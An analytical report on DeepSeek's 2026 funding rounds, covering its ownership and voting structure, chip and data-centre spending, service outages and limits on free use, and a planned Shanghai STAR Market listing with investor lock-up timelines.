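The price per yuan of registered capital is a better measure, because it works like a share price. It rose about 42%, from about 21,400 yuan in June to 30,400 in the second round. In mid-July, Jiang had reported talks at a valuation of $70 billion, or roughly 475 billion yuan, which would already have put the price about 35% above June's. So DeepSeek had asked for most of the increase within a month of closing the first round, and then raised its price only slightly while the amount of money doubled.

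The National AI fund's purchases support the 42% figure. The fund acquired about 45,900 yuan of new capital in the first round and 32,237 in the second. At 30,400 yuan per yuan of capital, the second purchase cost 980 million yuan, the same amount the fund reportedly spent in June. If it did spend the same sum both times, the price per yuan of capital rose by between 42% and 43%, whatever that sum was.

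Tencent invested 10 billion yuan in June, and that stake would be worth about 14.2 billion at the higher second-round price, at which Tencent bought again. It paid 20 billion yuan in total for about 4.0% of DeepSeek, which is worth about 24 billion on paper. CATL and the funds linked to it own about 2.8%. None of these investors can sell their shares yet, so the gains depend on someone paying a similar price years from now.

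### Who owns DeepSeek

DeepSeek has five direct shareholders. The percentages for January 2025 and November 2026 come from published records, and those for April and July are calculated from the registered capital.

| Direct shareholder | January 2025 | April 2026 | July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en | 99% | 66% | 60.19% | 49.70% |
| Liang Wenfeng | 1% | 34% | 31.01% | 25.60% |
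| Hangzhou Chengyan | – | – | – | 17.27% |
| Hangzhou Chengli | – | – | 8.52% | 7.04% |
| National AI fund | – | – | 0.28% | 0.39% |

The April increase gave Liang slightly more than a third of DeepSeek in his own name. The most important decisions need two thirds of the votes, so he could have blocked any of them with those shares alone. His direct stake fell to 31% in July, which was too small to do this, but by then he had other ways to control the company.

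Liang's direct stake is less than half of what he owns. He holds the rest through a partnership, Ningbo Cheng'en. In January 2025, Exovera, an American data company with government and commercial clients, published a profile of DeepSeek based on Chinese company records. According to the profile, Liang held 50.1% of Ningbo Cheng'en directly. Another partnership, Ningbo Chengxin, held 49.8%, and a small company called Ningbo Chengpu held the remaining 0.1%. Ningbo Chengxin belonged to Liang and several colleagues, including Zheng Dawei, Li Huan and Chen Zhe, who also appear in High-Flyer's records.

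Exovera lists a 68.21% stake in each of Ningbo Chengxin and Ningbo Chengpu. The table's heading refers to High-Flyer's parent group, but the stake is almost certainly Liang's own. If so, he owns 50.1% of Ningbo Cheng'en directly and another 34.0% through the other two companies, for a total of 84.1%. That matches the 84% stake in DeepSeek that the press reported he held in early 2025.

The same figures add up to the 67.42% that IT之家 published in November as an estimate of Liang's total stake in DeepSeek. His 84.1% of Ningbo Cheng'en gives him 41.82% of DeepSeek indirectly, and he holds another 25.60% directly. The exact match means that either the split inside Ningbo Cheng'en had not changed since January 2025 or whoever made the estimate relied on old records.

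| Share of DeepSeek's value | January 2025 | April 2026 | July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang | 84.3% | 89.5% | 81.7% | 67.4% |
| Other partners in Ningbo Cheng'en | 15.7% | 10.5% | 9.5% | 7.9% |
| Outside investors | 0% | 0% | 8.8% | 24.7% |

The April increase came partly at the expense of Liang's colleagues, whose combined share fell by a third before any outsider had invested. They may have received something in return that the register does not record. Like other existing shareholders, they also gained when DeepSeek's price later rose.

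The table does not include staff options. The five direct shareholders own 100% of the company, and none of them is a separate partnership for employees. Shares for employees could come from Ningbo Cheng'en, which would reduce the stakes of Liang and his colleagues. If DeepSeek issues new shares instead, it will dilute all shareholders, including Tencent and the state fund.

At the second-round price, Liang's 67.4% stake was worth about 408 billion yuan. The Hurun rich list of 27 October put his whole fortune at 280 billion, according to 郑. His stake after the first round was worth about 287 billion at the June price, so Hurun probably used the older valuation.

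### How many votes Liang controls

Liang's share of DeepSeek's value is 67.42%, but his share of the votes is smaller. His own shares and those of the two holding partnerships give him 49.91% of the votes, just short of a majority.

Control of DeepSeek therefore depends on Ningbo Cheng'en, a partnership that holds another 49.70%. According to Exovera's profile, Ningbo Chengpu ran the partnership in January 2025. Ningbo Chengpu had registered capital of only 30,000 yuan. Its legal representative, who signs on its behalf, was Liang Jian, who held the same post at another company in the group.

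Being a company's legal representative does not make someone its owner, and the shareholders can normally replace that person. If Liang Wenfeng holds the 68.21% stake in Ningbo Chengpu, he has more than two thirds of its shares and can decide who runs it. He would then control 99.61% of DeepSeek's votes, and the National AI fund has the other 0.39%.

The evidence for Liang's control is weakest here, because the record of who manages Ningbo Cheng'en is almost two years old. A change since then would be surprising, though. Liang designed two new partnerships in 2026 to keep investors from voting, so it would have made little sense to give up control of the older one, which has twice as many votes as the new ones combined.

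His voting share has barely changed as he has sold more of the company. It was about 99.72% after the July filing. Between July and November he gave up about 14 percentage points of DeepSeek's value but only about a tenth of a point of the votes, all of it to the National AI fund.

### How far the filings support the anonymous reports

Most of the anonymous reporting about the two rounds survives comparison with the register.

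| What unnamed sources reported | What the filings show |
|---|---|
| Investors put their money into partnerships that Liang manages | Confirmed for both rounds |
| The National AI fund bought its shares directly | Confirmed for both rounds |
| Tencent invested more than any other outsider in June, and CATL matched it in the second round | Confirmed by their shares of the partnerships |
| DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan at 500 billion pre-money | The new investors' stake fits almost exactly |
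| Liang invested 20 billion yuan in June | No new shares for him in July or November |
| Investors cannot sell for five years | Not a matter that the register records |
| DeepSeek was worth 615.5 billion yuan after the second round | Does not fit the other reported figures |

The companies' dates also match the reported timing of the rounds. Hangzhou Chengli was set up in mid-May, according to the *STAR Market Daily*, around the time Liang was meeting investors online. Hangzhou Chengyan followed on 21 August, while reporters were hearing that the second round had resumed. On 10 September, DoNews relayed a notice from Qichacha naming Liang and Hangzhou Chengce as its owners. 川观新闻 dates the large increase in its contributions to the end of October, when The Information reported that the round had closed.

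Liu Xiaojie writes that Tianyancha disclosed a Series A round of 51 billion yuan on 15 June, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks. The June entry can't have come from a filing of the new shares, because DeepSeek's only recorded change in capital that spring was the April increase, and the new shareholders did not appear until July. Tianyancha evidently lists funding news alongside official records, so a figure attributed to it is not necessarily official.

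The filings also do not establish how much investors paid overall. If every investor had paid half of what the press reported, their ownership percentages would have been the same and DeepSeek's valuation would have been half as high. Several reports of individual payments, the total and the valuation support the full amount. These reports agree with each other, but some may come from the same people.

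China Telecom and GigaDevice both invested in Hangzhou Chengyan under their own names, and both are listed companies that publish accounts. An audited figure for what either paid for its stake would settle the question of price. If China Telecom's accounts show that its 2.8696% of the partnership cost 3 billion yuan, then the partnership raised about 104.5 billion yuan and DeepSeek was worth about 605.5 billion.

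## What the money can buy: data centres, chips and staff

The two rounds brought DeepSeek about 156.5 billion yuan, or roughly 23 billion dollars, if everyone paid what the press reported. At published prices, that would pay for about half a gigawatt of data centre capacity, half of what DeepSeek is reportedly planning for a single site in Inner Mongolia. Getting the chips is harder than paying for them. In mid-November, two weeks after the second round reportedly closed, DeepSeek was so short of computing power that it began to ration free use of its chatbot.

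### What DeepSeek wants to spend it on

DeepSeek has not published a budget. The Shanghai Securities News gave the most direct account, reporting on 22 October that the second round would pay for model training, computing infrastructure and recruitment. The report relied on an unnamed source. Global Times relayed it in *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) and asked DeepSeek, which did not comment. The Chinese outlet Yicai attributed the same expectation only to "the market" in *调用量冲上全球第一，DeepSeek开始对免费用户“限额”了* (2026).

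Liang's remarks to investors in May are better evidence, if the leaked transcript is genuine. 李 and 温 (2026), in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, reported that an unnamed institution that had invested in DeepSeek confirmed the date and vouched for the content, which is more than Bloomberg could establish. Liang said that DeepSeek would buy as many chips as it could get at a reasonable price, according to *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*, an edited version published by 腾讯科技, Tencent's technology news service.

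When DeepSeek released V4 in April, it said the price of V4-Pro could fall considerably in the second half of the year, once Huawei was delivering its Ascend 950 chips in large numbers, according to the Vietnamese site index.vn. DeepSeek is probably short of chips, since it linked the possible price cut to a larger supply.

DeepSeek reportedly wanted a reserve in case the AI boom ended, so some of the money may stay in the bank for years. The company is also hiring. On 25 June, nine days after news that the first round had closed, it said in a recruitment notice that it was trying to at least double the size of every department, according to DoNews' *DeepSeek公司今年4月增资*. In September it opened about 150 more posts, aimed at senior engineers, Global Times reported.

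Even rapid hiring would use up little of the money. If DeepSeek grew to 600 people who cost an average of 3 million yuan a year each, its annual wage bill would be 1.8 billion yuan, a little over 1% of what the company raised. Liang said that pay was a small part of the budget at American laboratories too, despite individual offers of 100 million dollars.

Data may cost more. Models learn many skills from examples that experts have written or checked, work known as labelling, and Liang said that it occupied about half of DeepSeek's core researchers. In The Low Down's translation, he first says that DeepSeek lacks the capital to buy as much high-quality labelling as American companies do, since it costs no less in China. Two answers later, he says that money has little to do with it and that the work takes time. Both could be true if outside experts are expensive and few of them do the job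 well. Hiring more of them would at least free some of the researchers' time.

### Training and serving need the same chips

An AI company uses its chips to train models and to serve them. Training creates a model in a single job that can occupy thousands of connected chips for weeks or months, and the company decides the size of the job in advance. Serving, or inference, means running the finished model every time somebody asks it something. The cost of serving continues for as long as people use the model and depends on how much they use it. The company needs far more chips at busy times than at night.

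Liang told investors that DeepSeek bases the size of its models on the chips it has, and would train larger ones if it could. An unnamed industry analyst quoted by the Shanghai Securities News believed that DeepSeek was already training models with more than 2 trillion parameters. The analyst expected most leading Chinese models to have 5 to 8 trillion in 2027, and said some might reach 10 trillion.

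These figures do not directly determine the cost of computing, because DeepSeek's models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the number of calculations depends on how many are used. The total mainly determines how much memory the model needs. But developers usually train larger models on more data as well. If the parameters in use and the training data both tripled, training would take nine times as many calculations. The analyst's forecast that spending on compute could rise "several times" is therefore plausible, even if the parameter counts are guesses.

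Demand for serving has grown even faster. OpenRouter, a platform that gives software developers access to models from many companies, publishes weekly totals. The figures below come from Yicai and from *一个月崩了8次，活儿都没法干了* (2026), an article in the Chinese news magazine 中国新闻周刊.

| Week in 2026 | Model | Tokens handled (trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| 27 July to 2 August | V4 Flash | 7.2 |
| Week of 14 September | V4.1 Flash | 15.8 |
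| 19 to 25 October | V4.1 Flash | 33.6 |
| 9 to 15 November | V4.1 Flash | 59.2 |

DeepSeek launched V4.1 Flash on 10 September and updated it on 17 October. By November it was handling eight times as many tokens a week as its predecessor had in the summer, and it was the most used model on the platform.

Serving a model takes about two calculations per active parameter for each token, compared with six in training. By that measure, processing 59.2 trillion tokens takes as much computation as training the same model on almost 20 trillion, which is more than the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to train V3.

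The real load on DeepSeek's chips from OpenRouter was surely lower. Much of what developers send is text the model has already processed, and a server can reuse the stored results. Other companies can also host an open-weight model and take some of the traffic. But OpenRouter's figures leave out DeepSeek's own app and website, which had about 129 million monthly users in June, according to figures cited in Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Suffers Nearly Five-Hour AI Service Outage*.

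In May, Liang expected demand to limit business sales before compute did. He also thought further price cuts would attract little extra use, because everyone could already afford the models. By November that looked wrong, at least for the cheap Flash models.

### The outages and the limits on free use

DeepSeek's status page lists ten faults between 2 October and 15 November, seven of them in October, according to *因算力不足DeepSeek限定对话额度，近期故障了10次* (2026), an article in the Guangzhou newspaper 南方都市报. Most lasted minutes or tens of minutes, and many only slowed the service down.

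The worst disruption was on 15 October, when the chatbot and the paid developer interfaces (APIs) had problems from 8:11 am to 1:04 pm. DeepSeek later credited API customers for everything they had spent between 8 and 14 October. On 3 November, chat and two APIs partly failed again, and the same three services failed on 7 November, as EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Applies Fix After Nov. 7 Chat and API Service Disruption* (2026) reported. The third fault that month was on 15 November.

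From August to October, the status page showed the V4.1 Flash API working 99.46% of the time, which amounts to about 12 hours of lost service over the three months. 中国新闻周刊 calculated that the same rate would mean 47 hours a year.

A company can have outages even if it has enough chips. 李王明卉, a computer scientist at Tongji University in Shanghai, told the magazine that a failure under heavy traffic can also come from the way a company distributes requests, isolates faults or keeps spare systems. DeepSeek had not explained the October outage when Yicai Global asked about it.

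The limits on free use are stronger evidence, because DeepSeek itself gave a shortage of computing power as the reason. Users of the app and website began to report them on Sunday 15 November, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek users report chat limits as the service cites capacity constraints* (2026). There were three main changes:

- Users could no longer continue a long conversation after seven days without activity. Some reported a cut-off of only 72 hours.
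- The longest text a user could enter at once fell to about 40,000 characters.
- A daily quota applied, and some people used it up in less than two hours.

DeepSeek made no general announcement and did not say when it would lift the limits. The details come from in-app notices that users posted online. *DeepSeek成立以来首次限制免费用户* (2026), a 21st Century Business Herald article, called the limits the company's first restrictions on free users. It also described two milder ones from May, when DeepSeek limited how quickly free users could repeat a request and stopped them uploading files in expert mode. DeepSeek seems to have aimed these at people running automated programs through the free service.

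Long conversations are an obvious target for the limits. A model uses all the earlier tokens to produce each new one. Servers store intermediate results in the chips' memory to avoid repeating that work, and the stored data grows with the conversation. According to an analysis cited by 南方都市报, the limits would free memory held by idle chats.

That is probably only part of the explanation. Since 2024, DeepSeek has been able to keep such results on disk, which is much cheaper, so it would be odd to hold a week-old chat in scarce chip memory. More of the saving may come when the user returns. If the company has deleted the stored results by then, the model must process the whole conversation again before it can answer a new question.

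The new limits did not apply to paying API customers. An industry insider told Yicai that DeepSeek might have to choose between training, paid services and free chat. In November it evidently chose to limit free chat, which earns no revenue and which Liang regards as a by-product. Some users said they would pay to keep using the app, but DeepSeek offered no subscription.

### The planned data centre in Ulanqab

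DeepSeek's largest known project will not relieve this shortage soon. The company is developing a data centre of about one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, some 350 kilometres from Beijing. This is according to a Bloomberg report citing people familiar with the project, relayed in The Energy Mag's *DeepSeek Plans 1-Gigawatt AI Data Center in Inner Mongolia*. Part of the site could open in late 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek has not confirmed the project, and nobody has published a cost.

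Companies go to Ulanqab for cheap land, cheap electricity and cold air that makes cooling easier. The energy company Envision opened a campus there on 6 August with a planned capacity of two gigawatts, as Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) reported.

In September, TechNode (2026) reported, again citing Bloomberg, that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips. They would fill only part of the site, and the schedule depends on how many Huawei can make. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, also based on Bloomberg, says the chip model and number are not known, perhaps because it relied on an earlier report.

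Huawei says its Ascend 950 can do a quadrillion calculations a second at 8-bit precision, a low-precision format common in AI. That is about half as many as Nvidia's H100 can do, so on paper 160,000 Ascend 950s would match around 80,000 H100s. In May, Liang said that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 H100s, many of them added in the previous two months, according to Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei’s AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks*.

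DeepSeek reportedly wants the Ulanqab chips for serving users and has no current plan to train on them. Serving is easier to do on a new kind of chip. A small group of chips can handle a request on its own, so a broken chip affects only a few users. In training, thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly, so one slow or faulty part can hold up all the others. Using Huawei chips for serving would also free DeepSeek's Nvidia chips for training.

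Liang said that DeepSeek sets its API prices so that new equipment pays for itself in ten months. At the annualised revenue of 1 billion dollars reported in September, ten months of sales would bring in about 5.6 billion yuan. If his pricing rule holds, the equipment needed to serve paying customers in September was worth roughly that much, less than 4% of the money DeepSeek has raised. A gigawatt site makes sense only if DeepSeek expects far more paid use or is willing to serve a very large number of people for free.

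### How much computing 156.5 billion yuan buys

The cost of a data centre per gigawatt gives a rough answer.

1. At about 6.75 yuan to the dollar, 156.5 billion yuan is 23.2 billion dollars. This includes Liang's 20 billion yuan, which may not have arrived. Without it, the total is about 20 billion dollars.
2. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs 50 to 60 billion dollars, of which about 35 billion goes to Nvidia. For Huawei equipment, the research group Epoch AI estimates that a site in Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, has 351 megawatts of power for its computers and a cost of 13.3 billion dollars. That works out at about 38 billion dollars per gigawatt.
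3. Dividing 23.2 billion by these costs gives 0.39 to 0.46 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment, or 0.61 gigawatts of Huawei equipment.
4. DeepSeek will not spend everything on data centres. If it spent 60%, it could afford 0.23 to 0.28 gigawatts with Nvidia or 0.37 with Huawei.

By this estimate, the whole gigawatt at Ulanqab would cost about $38 billion, well over the two rounds combined. DeepSeek would have to build it in stages, lease part of it or raise more money.

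Huawei's chips, though, do less computing per gigawatt than Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates Horinger's computing power at the equivalent of 141,000 H100s. At the same cost per unit of computing, 23.2 billion dollars would buy the equivalent of about 250,000. Nvidia's B300, one of its recent chips, does about 2.3 times as many 8-bit calculations as an H100, and a server with eight of them draws about 14 kilowatts. At Huang's prices, the same sum would therefore buy the equivalent of 500,000 to 600,000 H100s.

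DeepSeek cannot buy at Huang's prices. An eight-chip B300 server cost 19 million yuan (about 2.8 million dollars) in China in October, while Huang's figures imply a price of around half a million dollars. At the Chinese price, all 156.5 billion yuan would buy about 66,000 chips, with nothing left for buildings or power.

| What DeepSeek buys | With all the money (gigawatts) | With 60% of it (gigawatts) | Computing power for all the money (H100 equivalents) |
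|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, at Huang's prices | 0.39–0.46 | 0.23–0.28 | 500,000–600,000 |
| Huawei, at Epoch AI's estimated cost | 0.61 | 0.37 | About 250,000 |
| Nvidia servers only, at Chinese prices | 0.12 | 0.07 | About 150,000 |

These figures are approximate, partly because Huang's is more than a year old and Epoch AI's costs are estimates. The calculation also assumes that Epoch AI's totals for Horinger cover the same buildings, and that site may have a different mix of Huawei chips from the one DeepSeek would buy. The Nvidia figures don't subtract the power used for cooling. The calculations exclude electricity costs, but at 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour, running 0.6 gigawatts for a year would cost only about 2 billion yuan.

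The ranking is more reliable than the exact numbers. An American company with the same money could buy about twice as much computing power as DeepSeek could. For DeepSeek, Huawei chips look like a better purchase than Nvidia chips at Chinese prices, even though each Huawei chip is much weaker.

The same prices help explain Liang's remark in May that 50 billion yuan could not pay for a model of the largest American size. He thought it would need 50,000 GB300 chips. If these cost the same as B300s, the total would be 94 billion yuan at the July price of 15 million yuan per server, nearly twice the first round, and 119 billion at the October price. After the second round, DeepSeek could in theory afford the chips, but it would have little left for research or for serving the finished model.

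### Whether DeepSeek can get the chips

Even before the second round, Liang doubted that he could spend the money quickly. He told investors in May that his purchasing department would be doing extremely well to spend 20 billion yuan in 2026. At that pace, 156.5 billion yuan would last almost eight years.

American export rules are part of the reason. In January 2026 the United States eased its ban for Nvidia's H200, the strongest Hopper chip, and agreed to consider applications case by case, with limits on quantity. The newer Blackwell chips, which include the B300 and GB300, remained banned. Reuters reported that month that the Chinese government had given DeepSeek conditional approval to buy H200s. How many it received is unknown. In October buyers were paying five times the American price for B300 servers, which suggests that the servers were still very hard to obtain, since buyers with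 a legal supply would not pay that much.

A second set of American restrictions covers the machines that make chips and limits what Huawei can produce. Huawei planned to ship about 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, according to index.vn, which expected this to fall short of demand. The 950PR and the 950DT use the same piece of silicon, so orders for one compete with orders for the other. DeepSeek's 160,000 chips for Ulanqab would equal about a fifth of that year's planned output. If DeepSeek spent all the money on Huawei equipment, it would need roughly two thirds of that output.

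DeepSeek is competing with larger customers for Huawei's chips. After it released V4 with support for them, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which is DeepSeek's largest outside investor, all approached Huawei about new orders, according to three people familiar with the talks cited in The Manila Times' *Big Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Huawei AI chips* (2026). DeepSeek had helped to create this competition by showing that the chips could run a leading model. ByteDance was already planning to spend more than 40 billion yuan on Huawei's Ascend chips in 2026, after buying almost none the year before, TechNode (2025) reported.

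Liang said that the software for Chinese chips was no longer a problem and that production capacity was the bottleneck, according to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026). The Chinese business site Huxiu published the leaked transcript as *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026). Huxiu's summary mentions 16,000 Huawei Ascend 950 cards, for which DeepSeek was adapting its models. DeepSeek was also working on TileLang, a programming tool that makes it easier to write code for different kinds of chip.

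In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash, TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. This is the company's own claim, and it covers serving the model rather than training it. But it means DeepSeek can spend some of its money on useful computing power without relying on Nvidia, as long as Huawei can supply the chips.

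The Horinger site, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, Epoch AI found in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026). Epoch AI noted that China has plenty of energy, but that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and its best ones use more power for the same work. Extra money for DeepSeek changes neither Huawei's output nor its chips' efficiency, so in the short term it mostly lets DeepSeek outbid other Chinese buyers or pay in advance for a place in the queue.

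### Rivals' budgets and the case for efficiency

DeepSeek's rounds were very large for a Chinese start-up, but its main competitors spend similar amounts much faster. OpenAI had revenue of 10 billion dollars and an adjusted operating loss of 10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). Its costs that quarter were therefore about 21 billion dollars, nearly as much as DeepSeek raised in both rounds. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that the Chinese company ByteDance planned 160 billion yuan of capital spending for 2026.

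| Company | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | $23 billion | Everything raised in both rounds |
| OpenAI | About $21 billion | Costs in the third quarter of 2026, before some items |
| Anthropic | $30 billion | Computing it agreed in November 2025 to buy from Microsoft |
| ByteDance | $23 billion | Planned capital spending for 2026 |
| Alibaba | $53 billion | AI and cloud spending promised in February 2025 for three years |

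The amounts are not strictly comparable. OpenAI's costs include salaries and marketing, and Anthropic's agreement with Microsoft is only one of several it has for computing. ByteDance and Alibaba also buy equipment for businesses unrelated to developing models, such as video and cloud hosting. The older plans may well have grown since. Still, ByteDance expected to spend as much in one year as DeepSeek has for several years.

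Liang says that DeepSeek needs less compute. He told investors that the company was one to two years behind the United States while using a twentieth of the compute, and that with a larger share he wanted to cut the gap to three or six months. He explained this partly by incentives. A company that makes its living by selling access to its models has little reason to make them cheaper to run, he argued, because lower costs soon mean lower prices and revenue. DeepSeek's staff, by contrast, cheered when it cut one of its prices to a quarter of the previous level. Liang also claimed that serving the same models would cost Alibaba or Tencent several times as much.

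There is good evidence that DeepSeek is unusually efficient, including the low cost of V3's final training run and the popularity of V4.1 Flash. According to Global Times, DeepSeek said that the October version of V4.1 Flash beat OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. OpenAI had already moved on to GPT-6 by then, so the claim fits Liang's description of a company that achieves the same results later and with fewer resources.

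DeepSeek publishes its methods, so its efficiency is an advantage only until other laboratories adopt them. If a technique halves the cost of training, a laboratory with twenty times as many chips will save far more in total than DeepSeek does. Cheaper models also attract more use, which is how DeepSeek ran out of capacity in November with one of the most economical models on the market.

Liang does not really treat efficiency as a substitute for chips either. He said that DeepSeek cuts the cost of each calculation partly so that it can train larger models, and that it is still far from the point where greater size stops helping. He also attributed the difference in talent between China and the United States to computing power, because researchers with few chips can run few experiments.

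On that view, the new money should help a great deal. Spending all of it on Huawei equipment would give DeepSeek about twelve times the computing power it had in May, if Huawei could supply the chips. That would still be only about an eighth of the computing power that Epoch AI's comparison implies for Colossus 2 alone.

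## Plans for a stock-market listing and what investors can expect

DeepSeek loses money and is unlikely to pay dividends soon, so its investors will profit only if they can sell their stakes for more than they paid. A stock-market listing is the obvious way to do that. DeepSeek reportedly plans to apply by the end of 2026 and to start trading in 2027 on the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies. It will probably apply later than planned. Even after a listing, most investors may have to wait until at least 2029 to sell. To justify the second-round price at 30 times earnings, DeepSeek would need a profit of about 20 billion yuan a year, three times its annual sales at the September 2026 rate.

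### From no hurry to a target date

Liu Xiaojie recalled in November that Liang used to say he was in no hurry to list DeepSeek and that a listing was not its purpose. His position changed within a month of the first round. TechNode's *DeepSeek may file mainland IPO application this year* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 15 July that DeepSeek was talking to banks and accountants about an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. 钛媒体's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙*, a column published the same day, reported that the company wanted its accounts ready by the end of December and would apply to list then or in early 2027.

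Reuters reported on 9 September that DeepSeek had hired CITIC Securities, one of China's largest securities firms, to prepare the listing. Its two sources said the company had not decided on the timing, size or price, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026). A person familiar with the matter confirmed the hiring to the 21st Century Business Herald. 金融界's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO* (2026) relayed that CITIC had begun due diligence, a check of the company's business and accounts, but had not yet signed a formal agreement.

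DeepSeek hired its first chief financial officer, Yan Wentao, who started on 21 September, according to 金融界's *DeepSeek大动作！首任CFO到位，芯片大佬拟砸50亿入局* (2026). Yan, born in 1991, studied environmental science and has spent his whole career in investment, first at Tencent and H Capital and from 2020 at GL Ventures. GL Ventures is the venture arm of Hillhouse, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek hires dealmaker as CFO ahead of possible IPO* (2026). Yan took part in investments in MiniMax, Zhipu and ByteDance, according to the *Securities Times* article *梁文锋，拟再投一家机器人公司* (2026). He therefore knows how investors value DeepSeek's rivals, but his published career includes no experience running a company's accounts.

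Staff incentives may again be one reason for listing. An unnamed source in 金融界's *传DeepSeek拟登陆科创板，聘请中信证券筹备IPO* (2026) said Liang hoped to use the proceeds to offer key researchers stronger incentives. DeepSeek hardly needs more cash for salaries after raising 156.5 billion yuan, but its employees still have no market where they can sell their shares.

Employees would have to wait for the money, because Chinese rules require those who use their options after a listing to promise to keep the shares for three years. That would suit Liang, who wants them to stay.

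### Why an application in 2026 looks unlikely

Before DeepSeek can apply for a listing, it must become a joint-stock company. It was still a limited liability company in November. It must also go through "tutoring", in which a securities firm teaches the directors and main shareholders the duties of a listed company and helps put the company's controls in order. The local securities regulator supervises the tutoring and publishes an entry when it begins.

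On 10 September, the 21st Century Business Herald found no tutoring entry for DeepSeek on the website of the regulator in Zhejiang province. Chinese outlets were still describing the listing as a plan in mid-November, and no report of a tutoring entry had appeared by early December.

Tutoring normally lasts at least three months. If DeepSeek had registered in the first week of December, it could have applied in March 2027 at the earliest. The chip designer Moore Threads began trading on the STAR Market in 2025, a little over five months after it applied. At that speed DeepSeek could list in August or September 2027, so the target for trading is still realistic. Some technology companies can also ask the exchange to review their drafts confidentially, so DeepSeek's preparations may be further along than they appear.

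A listing in 2027 would still be fast. China normally requires a company to have existed for three years before it applies, and DeepSeek met that requirement only in July 2026.

### What DeepSeek would have to disclose

The STAR Market accepts companies that lose money. One of the two routes DeepSeek could use requires a company to be worth at least 3 billion yuan and to have revenue of at least 300 million yuan in its latest financial year. DeepSeek's revenue was about 48 million yuan in 2025, but it passed 300 million within the first seven months of 2026. The company could use this route once it has audited accounts for 2026, which may be why the listing timetable depends on those accounts.

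The other route, known as the fifth standard, has no revenue requirement. Regulators originally used it mainly for drug developers and opened it to AI companies in 2025. In June 2026 the Shanghai exchange published a guideline on how it applies to developers of large models. According to 钛媒体, an applicant needs:

- a main business in developing large models, serving them or building applications on them
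- a clear technical lead, or a leading role in a major national AI task
- at least one model that it has released and that people use on a large scale
- a ranking in well-known Chinese or foreign model evaluations.

It also has to disclose its number of users, how much they use its models, its download rankings and where customers have deployed the models. The columnist thought the guideline could have been written for DeepSeek. DeepSeek would easily meet the conditions, but if it earns enough revenue in 2026, it may not need to rely on them.

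Either way, the prospectus would contain audited revenue and losses, a list of risks, the main customers and suppliers, and dealings with related companies such as High-Flyer. That is much more than investors were told before they put in their money. DeepSeek could ask for permission to leave out commercial or state secrets, which might well include its sources of chips. As long as DeepSeek was losing money, the exchange would place its shares in a separate tier and mark them as those of an unprofitable company.

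The STAR Market also lets founders hold shares with up to ten votes each. The arrangement must be in place before the listing, and each share carries only one vote on certain matters, including changes to the company's articles and the appointment of independent directors. Liang doesn't need such shares to keep control. If DeepSeek sold new shares equal to 10% of the enlarged company, his stake would fall from about 67% to 61%, but he would still control roughly 90% of the votes through his own shares and the partnerships.

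钛媒体's columnist expected regulators to ask how the partnership interests would turn into ordinary shares, and thought Liang would have to give up some control. The structure alone is unlikely to stop a listing. In 2020 the Shanghai exchange approved Ant's application while Jack Ma controlled the company through two partnerships. However, those partnerships held shares for insiders, not for companies such as Tencent. Regulators later stopped that listing for other reasons.

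A listing would do more to limit how Liang uses his votes. For example, if DeepSeek wanted to buy a large amount of computing power from High-Flyer, shareholders with an interest in the deal would have to abstain. That would exclude Liang and every partnership he controls, and leave the decision to the public shareholders and the National AI fund.

### When investors could sell

A listing does not by itself end the five-year lock-up, and Chinese law adds further restrictions. The dates below assume that DeepSeek applies in March 2027 and lists at the end of September. Each purchase is dated from the month the new owners appeared in the business register.

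| Restriction | First round: earliest sale | Second round: earliest sale |
|---|---|---|
| One year after listing, for all earlier shareholders | September 2028 | September 2028 |
| Three years after purchase, for anyone who bought in the year before the application | July 2029 | November 2029 |
| Three years after listing, for the controlling shareholder | September 2030 | September 2030 |
| Three full financial years after listing, for the controlling shareholder of a company that still loses money | January 2031 | January 2031 |
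| Five-year lock-up, counted from the closing | June 2031 | October 2031 |

The private lock-up lasts longer than any of the legal restrictions, so it determines when investors can sell unless DeepSeek shortens it. 腾讯科技's *DeepSeek科创板IPO加速，中信或为辅导机构* (2026) also reported that DeepSeek may cut the second round's lock-up to three years, the legal minimum for investors who buy shortly before a listing application.

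Even then, investors might have to wait longer than three years. Liang controls the partnerships that hold their shares, which gives him their votes. Regulators usually apply a controlling shareholder's selling restrictions to the entities that person controls. If they did so here, Tencent could not sell before September 2030, or January 2031 if DeepSeek was still losing money. First-round investors would then gain only five to nine months from a shorter lock-up.

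The three-year rule would also apply to the National AI fund, which reportedly has no lock-up. It could sell its first shares in July 2029, almost two years before investors bound by the five-year term could.

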